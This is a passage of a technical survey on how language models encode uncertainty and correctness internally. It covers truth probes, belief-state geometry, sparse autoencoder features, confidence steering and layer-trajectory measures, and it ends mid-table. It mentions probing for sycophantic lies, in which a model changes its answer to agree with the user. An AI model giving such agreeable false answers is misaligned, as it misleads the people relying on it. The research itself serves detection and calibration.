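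Ying and colleagues also show why failed transfer doesn't rule out a common signal. Their probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a single probe trained on all these kinds together did well on each. They conclude that broad truth directions exist alongside narrow ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of both. The mixture can also depend on the task and the instructions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found different directions for factual and reasoning tasks, and found that an instruction to judge correctness changed the geometry.

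The difference between the two averages always depends on the dataset used to compute it. Two averages can describe each set of questions well even when the direction from one average to the other differs between sets.

### Answers the models wrote themselves

All the scores so far are for answers that the researchers supplied. This method, known as teacher forcing, tests whether a model represents the correctness of text it reads, but not whether a probe would catch the model's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer on CommonsenseQA, where a model answers with a letter and scoring needs no judgement. In Qwen2-7B, the centroid rule scored 0.96 on supplied answers and 0.69 on answers the model had chosen.

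One likely reason is that a supplied wrong answer is often one the model would never have given. A probe can then succeed by detecting a mismatch between the text and the model's own predictions. That mismatch is mostly absent when the model has picked the answer itself.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used only models' own answers and reached a different conclusion about their geometry. They sampled up to 32 answers to each trivia question from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. After each answer they added the word "True" or "False", and they trained the probe to classify whether that word correctly described the answer. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not infer the label from an answer's length or style.

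A small neural network probe reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions, while the best linear probe, LDA, reached 0.61 to 0.71. Poor covariance estimates are unlikely to explain LDA's lower scores, because the probes were trained on at least 600,000 examples per model. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the correctness signal.

However, their design favours the non-linear probe. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The added word fits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero, and every linear probe scores at chance even though the first coordinate perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined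 the answer's correctness with the added word. The gap between the probes therefore doesn't show that correctness itself is represented non-linearly.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a count of 2 to 8 dimensions. They reduced Gemma-2-2B's hidden states to the directions of greatest variance and retrained the probe on what remained. With 16 directions, the AUROC on the original trivia questions fell only from 0.76 to 0.69. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the probe needed 256 directions to keep its full AUROC of 0.65, and with 16 it was no better than chance. They chose the directions by variance, not by label, so 256 is not a competing estimate of how many dimensions the signal occupies. But the result shows that directions a probe can do without on one dataset may matter on another.

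### Beliefs as positions on a surface

In the main rival description, a good predictor has to track several possibilities at once, so uncertainty is a position on a surface of possible beliefs, and right and wrong are just two regions of that surface. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial text from a source they knew completely.

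The source, Mess3, is in one of three modes and writes A, B or C, one letter at a time. Each mode produces one letter more often than the others, and the source stays in its current mode 90 per cent of the time. A reader sees the letters but not the modes, so the reader's belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each such set is a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty about one mode and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Mathematicians call this triangle a simplex, and it has more dimensions when there are more modes.

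Each new letter x moves the belief η to a new point η′:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

The entry in row i and column j of the table T(x) is the probability that a source in mode i writes x and moves to mode j. The denominator adds up the three results, so that dividing by it makes them sum to 1. For the letter A, the table is:

| From | To mode 1 | To mode 2 | To mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
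| Mode 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| Mode 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

A reader who starts with 1/3 on each mode and sees an A adds up each column and divides by 3, which gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. Dividing by their sum, 1/3, gives a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would raise the belief in the first mode to about 0.97. If the second symbol were a B instead, the belief would move to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The points that a reader can reach this way form a fractal inside the triangle.

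Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-number hidden states to predict the next letter, without ever showing it the modes or the beliefs. They then fitted a linear regression from its final hidden states to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared on a plane within the 64 dimensions. The fractal grew clearer during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone was not producing the pattern.

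A second source showed that such beliefs can contain more than output uncertainty. Some of its belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions only loosely (R² of 0.31). The hidden states of all layers together contained this geometry, but no single layer did.

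These sources have three to five modes and two or three letters, so they are much simpler than ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used more realistic text, written by Gemma-2-2B while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions, switching between them at random along a ring. A new 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text learned to track which direction was active. A linear regression on its best layer explained 49 per cent of the variance in the ideal reader's beliefs. The likeliest direction by the regression's estimate was the true one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal reader.

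The evidence is weaker in a full-size, unmodified model. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. The candidates seemed to relate to properties such as grammatical person and phrase complexity, not certainty.

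### Curved beliefs and what two labels miss

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found belief geometry in Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary language model. They prompted it with long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched the distribution's mean and spread. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the hidden states traced a smooth curve. Varying the spread, which is the model's uncertainty about the next number, produced another smooth curve.

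Linear probes could identify the mean at every layer, with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate further along the curve, so no single direction worked across the whole range.

Moving hidden states along the straight line between two averages can also widen the predicted distribution. Sarfati and colleagues took the mean difference between hidden states for 300 and 700 and added half of it to the states for 300. The predictions centred on 500, as they had hoped, but spread far more widely than the original standard deviation of 100. A flat simplex would produce the same effect, because the point halfway between "the mean is 300" and "the mean is 700" is an equal mixture of the two, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. To reach "the mean is 500", the path has to curve away from the line. The researchers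 caution that their evidence is limited to numbers, where a continuous scale is easy to define.

For a belief with only two options, the rival descriptions are equivalent. The triangle shrinks to a line segment, which looks the same as an ordinary linear feature, so Levinson did not search for two-cornered shapes. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a model could develop such a feature. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because distinguishing the two kinds of text improved its predictions. A belief about whether a text is reliable would therefore look like a shift between two averages.

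The descriptions differ on the states between the two extremes, and labels of only "right" or "wrong" aren't enough to determine which description is correct. Suppose a model's belief p that a statement is true gives the hidden state (p, 4p(1 − p)). The first coordinate is the belief itself, and the second measures indecision, which is 0 at either extreme and 1 when p is a half.

| Belief p | Hidden state | Label |
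|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | Wrong |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75) | Wrong |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) | Right |
| 1 | (1, 0) | Right |

The wrong answers average (0.125, 0.375) and the right ones (0.875, 0.375), so the mean difference is (0.75, 0). Indecision, the second coordinate, has the same average in both groups and so doesn't appear in the difference. The centroid rule sorts all four answers correctly, so a more flexible classifier can't improve on it. A curve like this one would therefore produce equal performance from simple and complex classifiers.

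Adding a third group, statements with p = 0.5, would reveal the bend. Their hidden state is (0.5, 1), well off the line between the other two averages, whereas a pure shift would put them on it. Testing this on real statements requires a graded label, such as semantic entropy sorted into several levels, instead of TruthfulQA's two categories.

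## The view that models hold several separate uncertainty signals

A probe learns to separate examples by their labels, so researchers looking for uncertainty in hidden states must first choose which labels to use. Different labels can give different directions in the same layer of a model. Some researchers conclude that models have several separate uncertainty signals, but others find that the same layers and features serve more than one kind of uncertainty.

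### How the label defines the direction

Suppose a model answers each of four questions ten times.

| Question | Ten answers | Expected correctness | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris every time | 1 | 0 bits |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney every time | 0 | 0 bits |
| Birthplace of a minor poet | The right town five times, one wrong town five times | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Birthplace of an obscure poet | Ten different wrong towns | 0 | 3.3 bits |

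Expected correctness is the share of the model's answers to a question that are right. It groups the Australian question with the one about the obscure poet, because the model always gets both wrong. Semantic entropy groups the Australian question with the French one, because the model always gives the same answer to each. So a probe trained on one label won't necessarily find the direction for the other.

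Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced probes for expected correctness and called their output P(IK), the probability that "I know". Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of label in *SCIURus*. They had a model answer each question 32 times, saved the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, and trained a logistic probe to predict the share of answers that were right. If the model answers a question correctly 47 per cent of the time, the probe should output 0.47. Because the hidden state precedes the answer, the probe estimates whether the model is likely to succeed, not whether a particular answer is right.

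Probes for semantic entropy don't need an answer key, because the label depends only on how much the model's own answers vary. For the same reason, they can't flag a confident mistake such as "Sydney". Cho and colleagues give this explanation for the failure of their entropy-trained probes.

Other researchers treat uncertainty as a category beside true and false. Contrast-consistent search, the method of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), has no such category. It ends each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a probe without labels. The probe's probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, should minimise

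(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right part is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both versions has a loss of 0.25, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs for every statement towards true or false, even if the model has no information about whether it is true.

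*Does It Know?*, a 2023 extension, adds an "uncertain" class, still without using labels. Discarding the statements in this class made the remaining true-or-false predictions more accurate. The paper also introduces a test set of dated news facts, some falsified, so researchers can pick events too recent for a given model to have learned about.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and statements labelled "true", "false" or "neither". The "neither" statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." For each class, they trained a probe to separate it from the other two. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence. The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact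 opposites, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that truth and falsehood do not share a single axis.

A third class of statements can produce this result even if truth and falsehood share an axis. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1). Subtracting the average of the other two classes from the true average gives (1.5, −0.5), and the same calculation for false gives (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine similarity of these directions is −0.8. It would be −1 if the invented statements averaged (0, 0), halfway between the true and false ones. The measurement therefore shows that the invented statements lie off the line between true and false, as on the curved surface of beliefs described earlier.

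The reason the invented statements are there is less clear. It could be a signal for not knowing or a reaction to strange names, since only this class contains words like "Staakess". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for more natural examples. The answer matters for later work because *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses their probe's probabilities to estimate how far a model supports each of the three options.

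### One direction for each dataset

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) make the most direct claim that models hold several separate uncertainty signals, in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*. They used nine models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 16 datasets, ranging from trivia and school science to mathematics and programming. For each model and dataset, they labelled each question by whether the model answered it correctly, then trained a logistic probe at every layer to predict this label. They call the probe's weights the uncertainty direction for that dataset and layer.

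At the best layer for each dataset, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.89. Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with 0.5, which is a fair baseline only if right and wrong answers are equally common. When a model gets 80 per cent of questions wrong, always predicting "wrong" gives an accuracy of 0.8.

The directions overlapped very little. At layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, nearly every pair had a cosine similarity close to 0. A probe that worked on its own dataset usually performed close to chance on the others. The main exceptions were between similar datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a probe from any of three sets of mathematics problems also worked on the other two.

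The labels in this study record only correctness, so its "types" of uncertainty are really kinds of question. *U-Space* (2026) instead varies the source of the uncertainty. It uses matched pairs of prompts in which only one prompt is ambiguous, incomplete, based on conflicting evidence or more generally doubtful. None of the prompts contain an explicit word for uncertainty. For the generally doubtful pairs, translating the difference between hidden states into vocabulary gave "dubious" and "questionable", but also "weird" and "prank", so these pairs may differ in how implausible a claim is as well as how uncertain it is.

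Cohen and colleagues also studied the effects of depth, model size and training. In Mistral-7B, the probes were most accurate on average at layer 17 of 32. Across models, the most reliable layers were between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. Model size made little difference. The table shows best-layer accuracy averaged over the 16 datasets.

| Model | Average accuracy |
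|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B with IDK-tuning | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 0.72 |

Cohen and colleagues report that instruction tuning helps, as does IDK-tuning, which gives a model a special token for "I don't know". The averages in the table support this only for Llama. Cohen and colleagues' curves average all datasets at the same layer, whereas the table uses the best layer for each dataset, so extra training may do more to bring those best layers closer together than to strengthen the signal. The researchers also found that probes transferred better between datasets after either kind of training, so the number of separate directions may depend on how a model was trained.

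### What low cosine similarity and poor transfer prove

As with truth, near-zero cosines and failed transfer do not rule out a shared signal. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, each with a variance of 1 among right answers and among wrong answers. The average states for right and wrong answers differ by (1, 3, 0) on trivia and by (1, 0, 3) on mathematics. Only the first coordinate helps distinguish right from wrong answers in both subjects.

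The mean differences for trivia and mathematics have a cosine similarity of 0.1. With Gaussian spread, the trivia direction reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on trivia but only 0.59 on mathematics, whereas the first coordinate alone would reach 0.76 on both. The trivia direction includes this shared coordinate but gives three times as much weight to another coordinate, which is only noise on mathematics questions.

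Noise in the probes can also lower the cosine similarity between their weights. In Ying and colleagues' data, the hidden states had 8,192 coordinates but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The data barely vary along thousands of directions, so a probe's weights there hardly affect its predictions and can be almost arbitrary. Two probes can therefore give similar scores despite a low cosine. A useful baseline would be the cosine between probes trained on two halves of the same dataset. If that is also low, a low cosine between probes trained on different datasets is weak evidence of separate signals.

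A single probe that works on every dataset also doesn't prove that there is a single signal. Without the shared coordinate, the differences in the example would be (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The direction (0, 1, 1) would still reach an AUROC of 0.93 on both datasets, because it adds two separate signals.

Removing directions and then training new probes is more informative. Ying and colleagues did this for truth. They found directions that separated true from false statements in every domain they tested, the best of them with accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00. They then removed these directions, along with those that only some domains shared, and trained new probes on each domain. The new probes still worked well in their own domain but were near chance in the others. This supports their view that broad and narrow truth directions coexist. The same procedure could test whether Cohen and colleagues'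 datasets share an uncertainty signal.

### Internal accuracy and stated confidence

Comparing a model's chance of being right with its verbalised confidence tests for separate signals better than comparing two datasets, because both labels can apply to the same question. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for accuracy and verbalised confidence in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their most detailed accuracy label was the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right. For verbalised confidence, they asked the model to rate, without solving the problem, how sure it was that it could solve it, from 0 to 100.

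On new questions, linear probes explained up to 55 per cent of the variance in accuracy and 85 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. In the layer-by-layer results, which are for Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions were nearly perpendicular.

Computing the directions from mean differences gave different angles in the same model. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21, an angle of 75 degrees. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution, it fell to −0.63 at layer 15, an angle of 129 degrees. The angle therefore depends on the method and the prompt.

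The instruction to both rate and solve a problem is enough to reverse the relationship, without any written reasoning. Miao and Ungar recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt asks for the rating before the solution. They nevertheless call the reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with rating it.

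The researchers also checked whether the two kinds of information overlapped beyond the two single directions, which were at right angles. They found ten directions for each label and compared the two sets. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees for random sets. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96 to 99 per cent of its explained variance. Removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96 per cent, depending on the layer. This is the best evidence in the study that the two kinds of information are mostly separate, although the 72 per cent figure shows some overlap.

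For the steering experiment, Miao and Ungar added 11 notes to the confidence prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, while others encouraged it to trust itself. The steering vector is the average difference between hidden states that led to high and low ratings on the same question. Adding it raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65 to 99, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23. The effect was smaller elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings on TruthfulQA, for example, moved only between 53 and 64.

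The high and low ratings come largely from different notes, so the vector may also include the difference between a bold instruction and a cautious one. However, a vector from mathematics problems also shifted ratings on trivia and general knowledge.

Miao and Ungar then combined the two directions. For each question, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of being right, and steering pushes the stated confidence towards that estimate. Expected calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

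The improvement shows that the hidden states contain accuracy information that the stated ratings leave out. It doesn't show that the two directions are independent, because the method requires only a good estimate and a way to change the rating. One observation suggests that they are linked. When the model rated and solved a problem in the same response, steering its confidence also made its answers less accurate.

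### Separate features for uncertainty and mistakes

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, searched for separate signals without training a probe for each label. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

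Here x is the hidden state, z is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. Training keeps x̂ close to x while using as few features as possible. For example, if one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (3, 4) needs only that feature, with a strength of 5 (ignoring the offsets b). The autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 features per layer, eight times the number of coordinates in a hidden state. Each feature is more likely than a coordinate to match a recognisable concept.

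Patel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions and computed the entropy over the four answer letters. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

Groups A and C contain right answers that differ in confidence, while groups A and B contain confident answers that differ in correctness. The researchers kept features that were significantly more active (p < 0.05) in B, C, or both than in A. The search did not use group D. The last two columns show how many features stay in their class when the questions are split at the median entropy instead.

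| Class | More active than in A | Llama | Gemma | Same class at median, Llama | Same class at median, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | In C only | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | In B only | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Confounded | In B and C | 102 | 934 | 90.2% | 63.1% |

Only 7.5 per cent of Llama's pure incorrectness features keep their class at the median split, and most of the others become confounded. A feature counts as "pure" because it fails one of the two tests, but it may fail because there are too few questions to detect a small difference. The median split includes every question, so more features pass both tests. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter split isolates the clearest cases. They acknowledge that they did not correct for testing thousands of features, so some of those in the table will have passed by chance.

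In all three classes, the features' effect sizes (the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations) grow with depth, from negligible in the first third of the layers to largest in the last third. The strongest pure uncertainty features exceed 6, while the other two classes stay below 0.8. Part of this contrast follows from the labels. Entropy is computed directly from the output, so late features that help set the probabilities of the answer letters will differ between confident and uncertain questions, whereas correctness depends on an answer key that the model has no access to.

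To test what the features do, Patel and colleagues set selected ones to zero at the final token and let the model continue.

- **Pure incorrectness.** Suppressing these features one at a time changed Llama's accuracy by an average of −0.03 percentage points. The average in Gemma was −0.01.
- **Pure uncertainty.** The most damaging single feature cost Llama 10.2 points of accuracy, and the worst in Gemma cost 8.7. But 63 of the 160 features tested in Llama passed a screen for lowering entropy without hurting accuracy. Suppressing those 63 together hardly changed accuracy.
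- **Confounded.** The researchers suppressed all the features that passed the same screen, 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma. On new questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent and its entropy fell by 75 per cent, from 0.824 to 0.205. Gemma's accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Suppressing random features that had passed the screen changed almost nothing.

Patel and colleagues conclude that pure uncertainty features are essential, pure incorrectness features are inert, and confounded features are harmful. "Essential" is too strong, because more than a third of the tested uncertainty features can be removed without loss. It is uncertain whether the incorrectness features are inert, because the researchers tested them one at a time, and other features could compensate for the loss of one. Removing the confounded features made Llama much more confident but only slightly more accurate, which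 would be a poor trade-off for anyone who relies on its probabilities.

Three confounded features from layer 18 of Llama predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 of output entropy, while pure incorrectness features stayed near chance. On these questions, the features that best predicted mistakes also responded to uncertainty, which fits poorly with a separate correctness signal.

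### Evidence for shared signals

Teplica and colleagues directly tested whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the information about whether that answer is right. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and measured uncertainty with the P(IK) probe.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the embeddings of a question's subject, such as "Google Street View", with zeros. This lowered both the probability of the right answer and the probe's estimate. They then restored one hidden state at a time from an unaltered run. If the same parts of the model determine both values, a hidden state that restores half of the lost probability should also restore half of the drop in the probe's estimate. In most of the models, this rule explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the answer's probability.

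In another experiment, Teplica and colleagues set the output of individual attention or MLP components to zero. The change in the probe's estimate predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, although the median share of variance explained was only 33 per cent. They conclude that models estimate their knowledge with the same circuits that recall the facts.

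The restoration experiment left out questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5 per cent or less, including confident mistakes, where certainty and correctness differ most. The conclusion also concerns where a model computes the information, not the direction in which the model stores the information. One layer can write an answer's identity and its reliability along two perpendicular directions, so shared circuits are compatible with Miao and Ungar's near-zero cosine.

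Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found features that several ways of expressing uncertainty share. They gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. Ruling out two boxes settles where the pencil is, but ruling out only one does not. They identified 20 features that made the model write "might" or "could", then tripled the strength of those features on puzzles where the model had been too certain.

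Intervening on one set of features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident statements and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know". But when the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings fell below 5. The model had already put an average probability of 0.95 on "5", so the intervention may have pushed it towards uncertainty too weakly to change the rating. These results suggest that hedging and abstaining share a signal in this one model, but they don't show whether numerical ratings use it.

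Confidence probes can also carry over between languages. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on French questions to predict whether a model's answer was right, then tested it on five other languages without retraining. The probe uses a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers. The table shows the probe's AUROC for Qwen3 8B at the last token of the answer, on two sets of translated questions.

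| Language | MKQA | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| French (training language) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.72 |

A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 on MKQA, so the French probe missed much of the signal in Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues found that probes generally transfer less well between less similar languages, though the French probe did better on Russian than on English in MKQA. When they removed one group of neighbouring layers at a time from the weighted average, the middle layers mattered most.

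This is good evidence against a completely separate correctness signal for each language. It is compatible with the poor transfer in Cohen and colleagues' study, because translation changes the words but not the kind of question. A model could use one signal for trivia in both French and Russian and another for mathematics in both.

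## The view that uncertainty shows in the path through the layers

Most of the probes described so far use the hidden state from a single layer, so they don't measure how it developed across earlier layers. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so a token's hidden states form a path. Two paths can end at nearly the same point even if one is direct and the other starts in a different direction and turns back in late layers. If uncertainty about an answer causes that kind of detour, the path could reveal uncertainty that isn't apparent from the last hidden state.

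### Measuring a path

The two invented paths below pass through three layers. Both start from the embedding (0, 3) and end at (4, 3), so a probe on the last hidden state couldn't tell them apart.

| | Direct path | Winding path |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 adds | (1, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Layer 2 adds | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Layer 3 adds | (1, 0) | (3, −4) |
| Path length | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 |
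| Turning angles | 0°, 0° | 127°, 127° |
| Progress after each layer | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.24, 1 |
| Cosine of each update with the whole movement | 1, 1, 1 | 0.6, −1, 0.6 |

Path length is the sum of the lengths of the updates, Σ |h(l+1) − h(l)|. The turning angle is the angle between one update and the next, so 0° means the same direction and 180° means the opposite direction. Progress towards the endpoint is the cosine similarity between the movement so far and the whole movement from start to end. After layer 2, the winding path has moved (1, 4) and the whole movement is (4, 0), so the cosine is 1/√17, or about 0.24. A reversal is an update whose cosine similarity with the whole movement is negative, as at layer 2 of the winding path.

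The shape of a path depends on the kind of text as well as on the model's uncertainty. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured path length and turning angles in three small models. The average turning angle was 41 to 48 degrees for prompts that called for reasoning or analogy, but 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that varied in wording. A path feature that separates right answers from wrong ones may therefore partly be separating easy questions from hard ones.

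### Eleven features of the MLP updates

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. They gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded what each layer's MLP added at the last token of the prompt. They define the path as the running sum of these updates. This sum leaves out the embedding and the attention outputs, so it does not end at the model's final hidden state.

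At every layer, they computed eleven features:

- **Size:** the update's length relative to the average update, and the share of the total path length covered so far.
- **Local shape:** the update's cosine similarity with the previous update, 1 minus that cosine (which they call curvature), and the update's cosine similarity with the running sum.
- **Relation to the endpoint:** the running sum's cosine similarity with the endpoint, and four features based on the update's own cosine c with the endpoint. Two of these are c itself under different names, one keeps only its negative part (a reversal), and one is the sideways share of the update, √(1 − c²).
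- **Efficiency:** the length of the running sum divided by the path length so far. For the movements in the example, this ends at 4/4 = 1 for the direct path and 4/12 = 0.33 for the winding one.

Because of the overlaps, the eleven features contain seven distinct quantities. Multiplying every update by ten leaves all of them unchanged, so none depends on the overall length of a model's vectors.

The researchers trained a logistic probe on these features to predict whether the model's top answer was wrong. The probe used each feature twice, once unchanged and once multiplied by the probability of the top answer. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets of 10,000 questions each, covering exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), common sense (HellaSwag), dialogue replies (HaluDial) and summaries (HaluSum).

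The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) measures how well a method picks out the questions a model should decline. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on through all the answers. A lower AURC is better. If four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. Moving the mistake to last place lowers it to 0.06. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100.

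| Model and questions | Highest output probability | Path probe | Probe on raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.5 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.2 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HaluSum | 25.6 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B, CosmosQA | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The path probe beat the highest output probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 21.8 points. The gains were largest where the output probability did worst. A version of the probe that didn't use the output probability still beat it in 35 combinations, so the path features are informative by themselves.

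Some of the gain could come from training. The path probe learned from thousands of labelled questions, whereas the highest output probability involves no training. If a small model picks "A" too often, for example, a trained probe can learn to assign lower confidence to that answer. A probe trained on the probabilities of all four letters would be a fairer baseline.

The comparison with raw hidden states is less favourable to the path probe. Eusebi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hidden states of all layers and report that the path probe matched or beat it in 24 combinations. In their full results, the path probe matched or beat the network in 10, and the count reaches 24 only if deficits of up to one point are treated as matches. On the dialogue and summary questions, where the path probe gains most over the output probability, the network trained on raw hidden states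 did better than the path probe in all nine models.

But the path features are easier to interpret. In Qwen2.5-14B, mistakes on the summary questions were associated with large updates in the last quarter of the layers, especially updates that pointed in a different direction from the running sum. Mistakes in reading comprehension were associated with sideways movement around the middle layers. The paper describes the summary mistakes as "premature commitment", which is hard to reconcile with its coefficients, because paths that already lined up with their endpoint just past the middle of the network were more likely to belong to correct answers.

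Eusebi and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers with nearly equal output probabilities and found that their paths still differed. The path therefore contains information that the top probability lacks. The last hidden state might also contain that information, because two very different vectors can give the same top probability. Testing the central claim would require comparing right and wrong answers whose last hidden states match, or checking whether adding the path improves a probe trained on the last hidden state.

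### Are winding paths a sign of doubt?

An earlier method uses the whole hidden state and no labels. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a model's answer, which gives one vector per layer, from h₀ to h_L. For each pair of neighbouring layers they computed the distance M between the two vectors and the angle A between them. Their first score, CoE-R, is

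CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [ M(h_l, h_{l+1}) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(h_l, h_{l+1}) / A(h₀, h_L) ]

A is the angle between two hidden states as seen from the origin, which is different from the turning angle between two updates. The direct path in the example never turns, but the angles between its successive hidden states are 18, 27 and 8 degrees, which add up to the 53 degrees between start and end. On the winding path, the angles are 23, 15 and 45 degrees.

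| | Relative distance, averaged | Relative angle, averaged | CoE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
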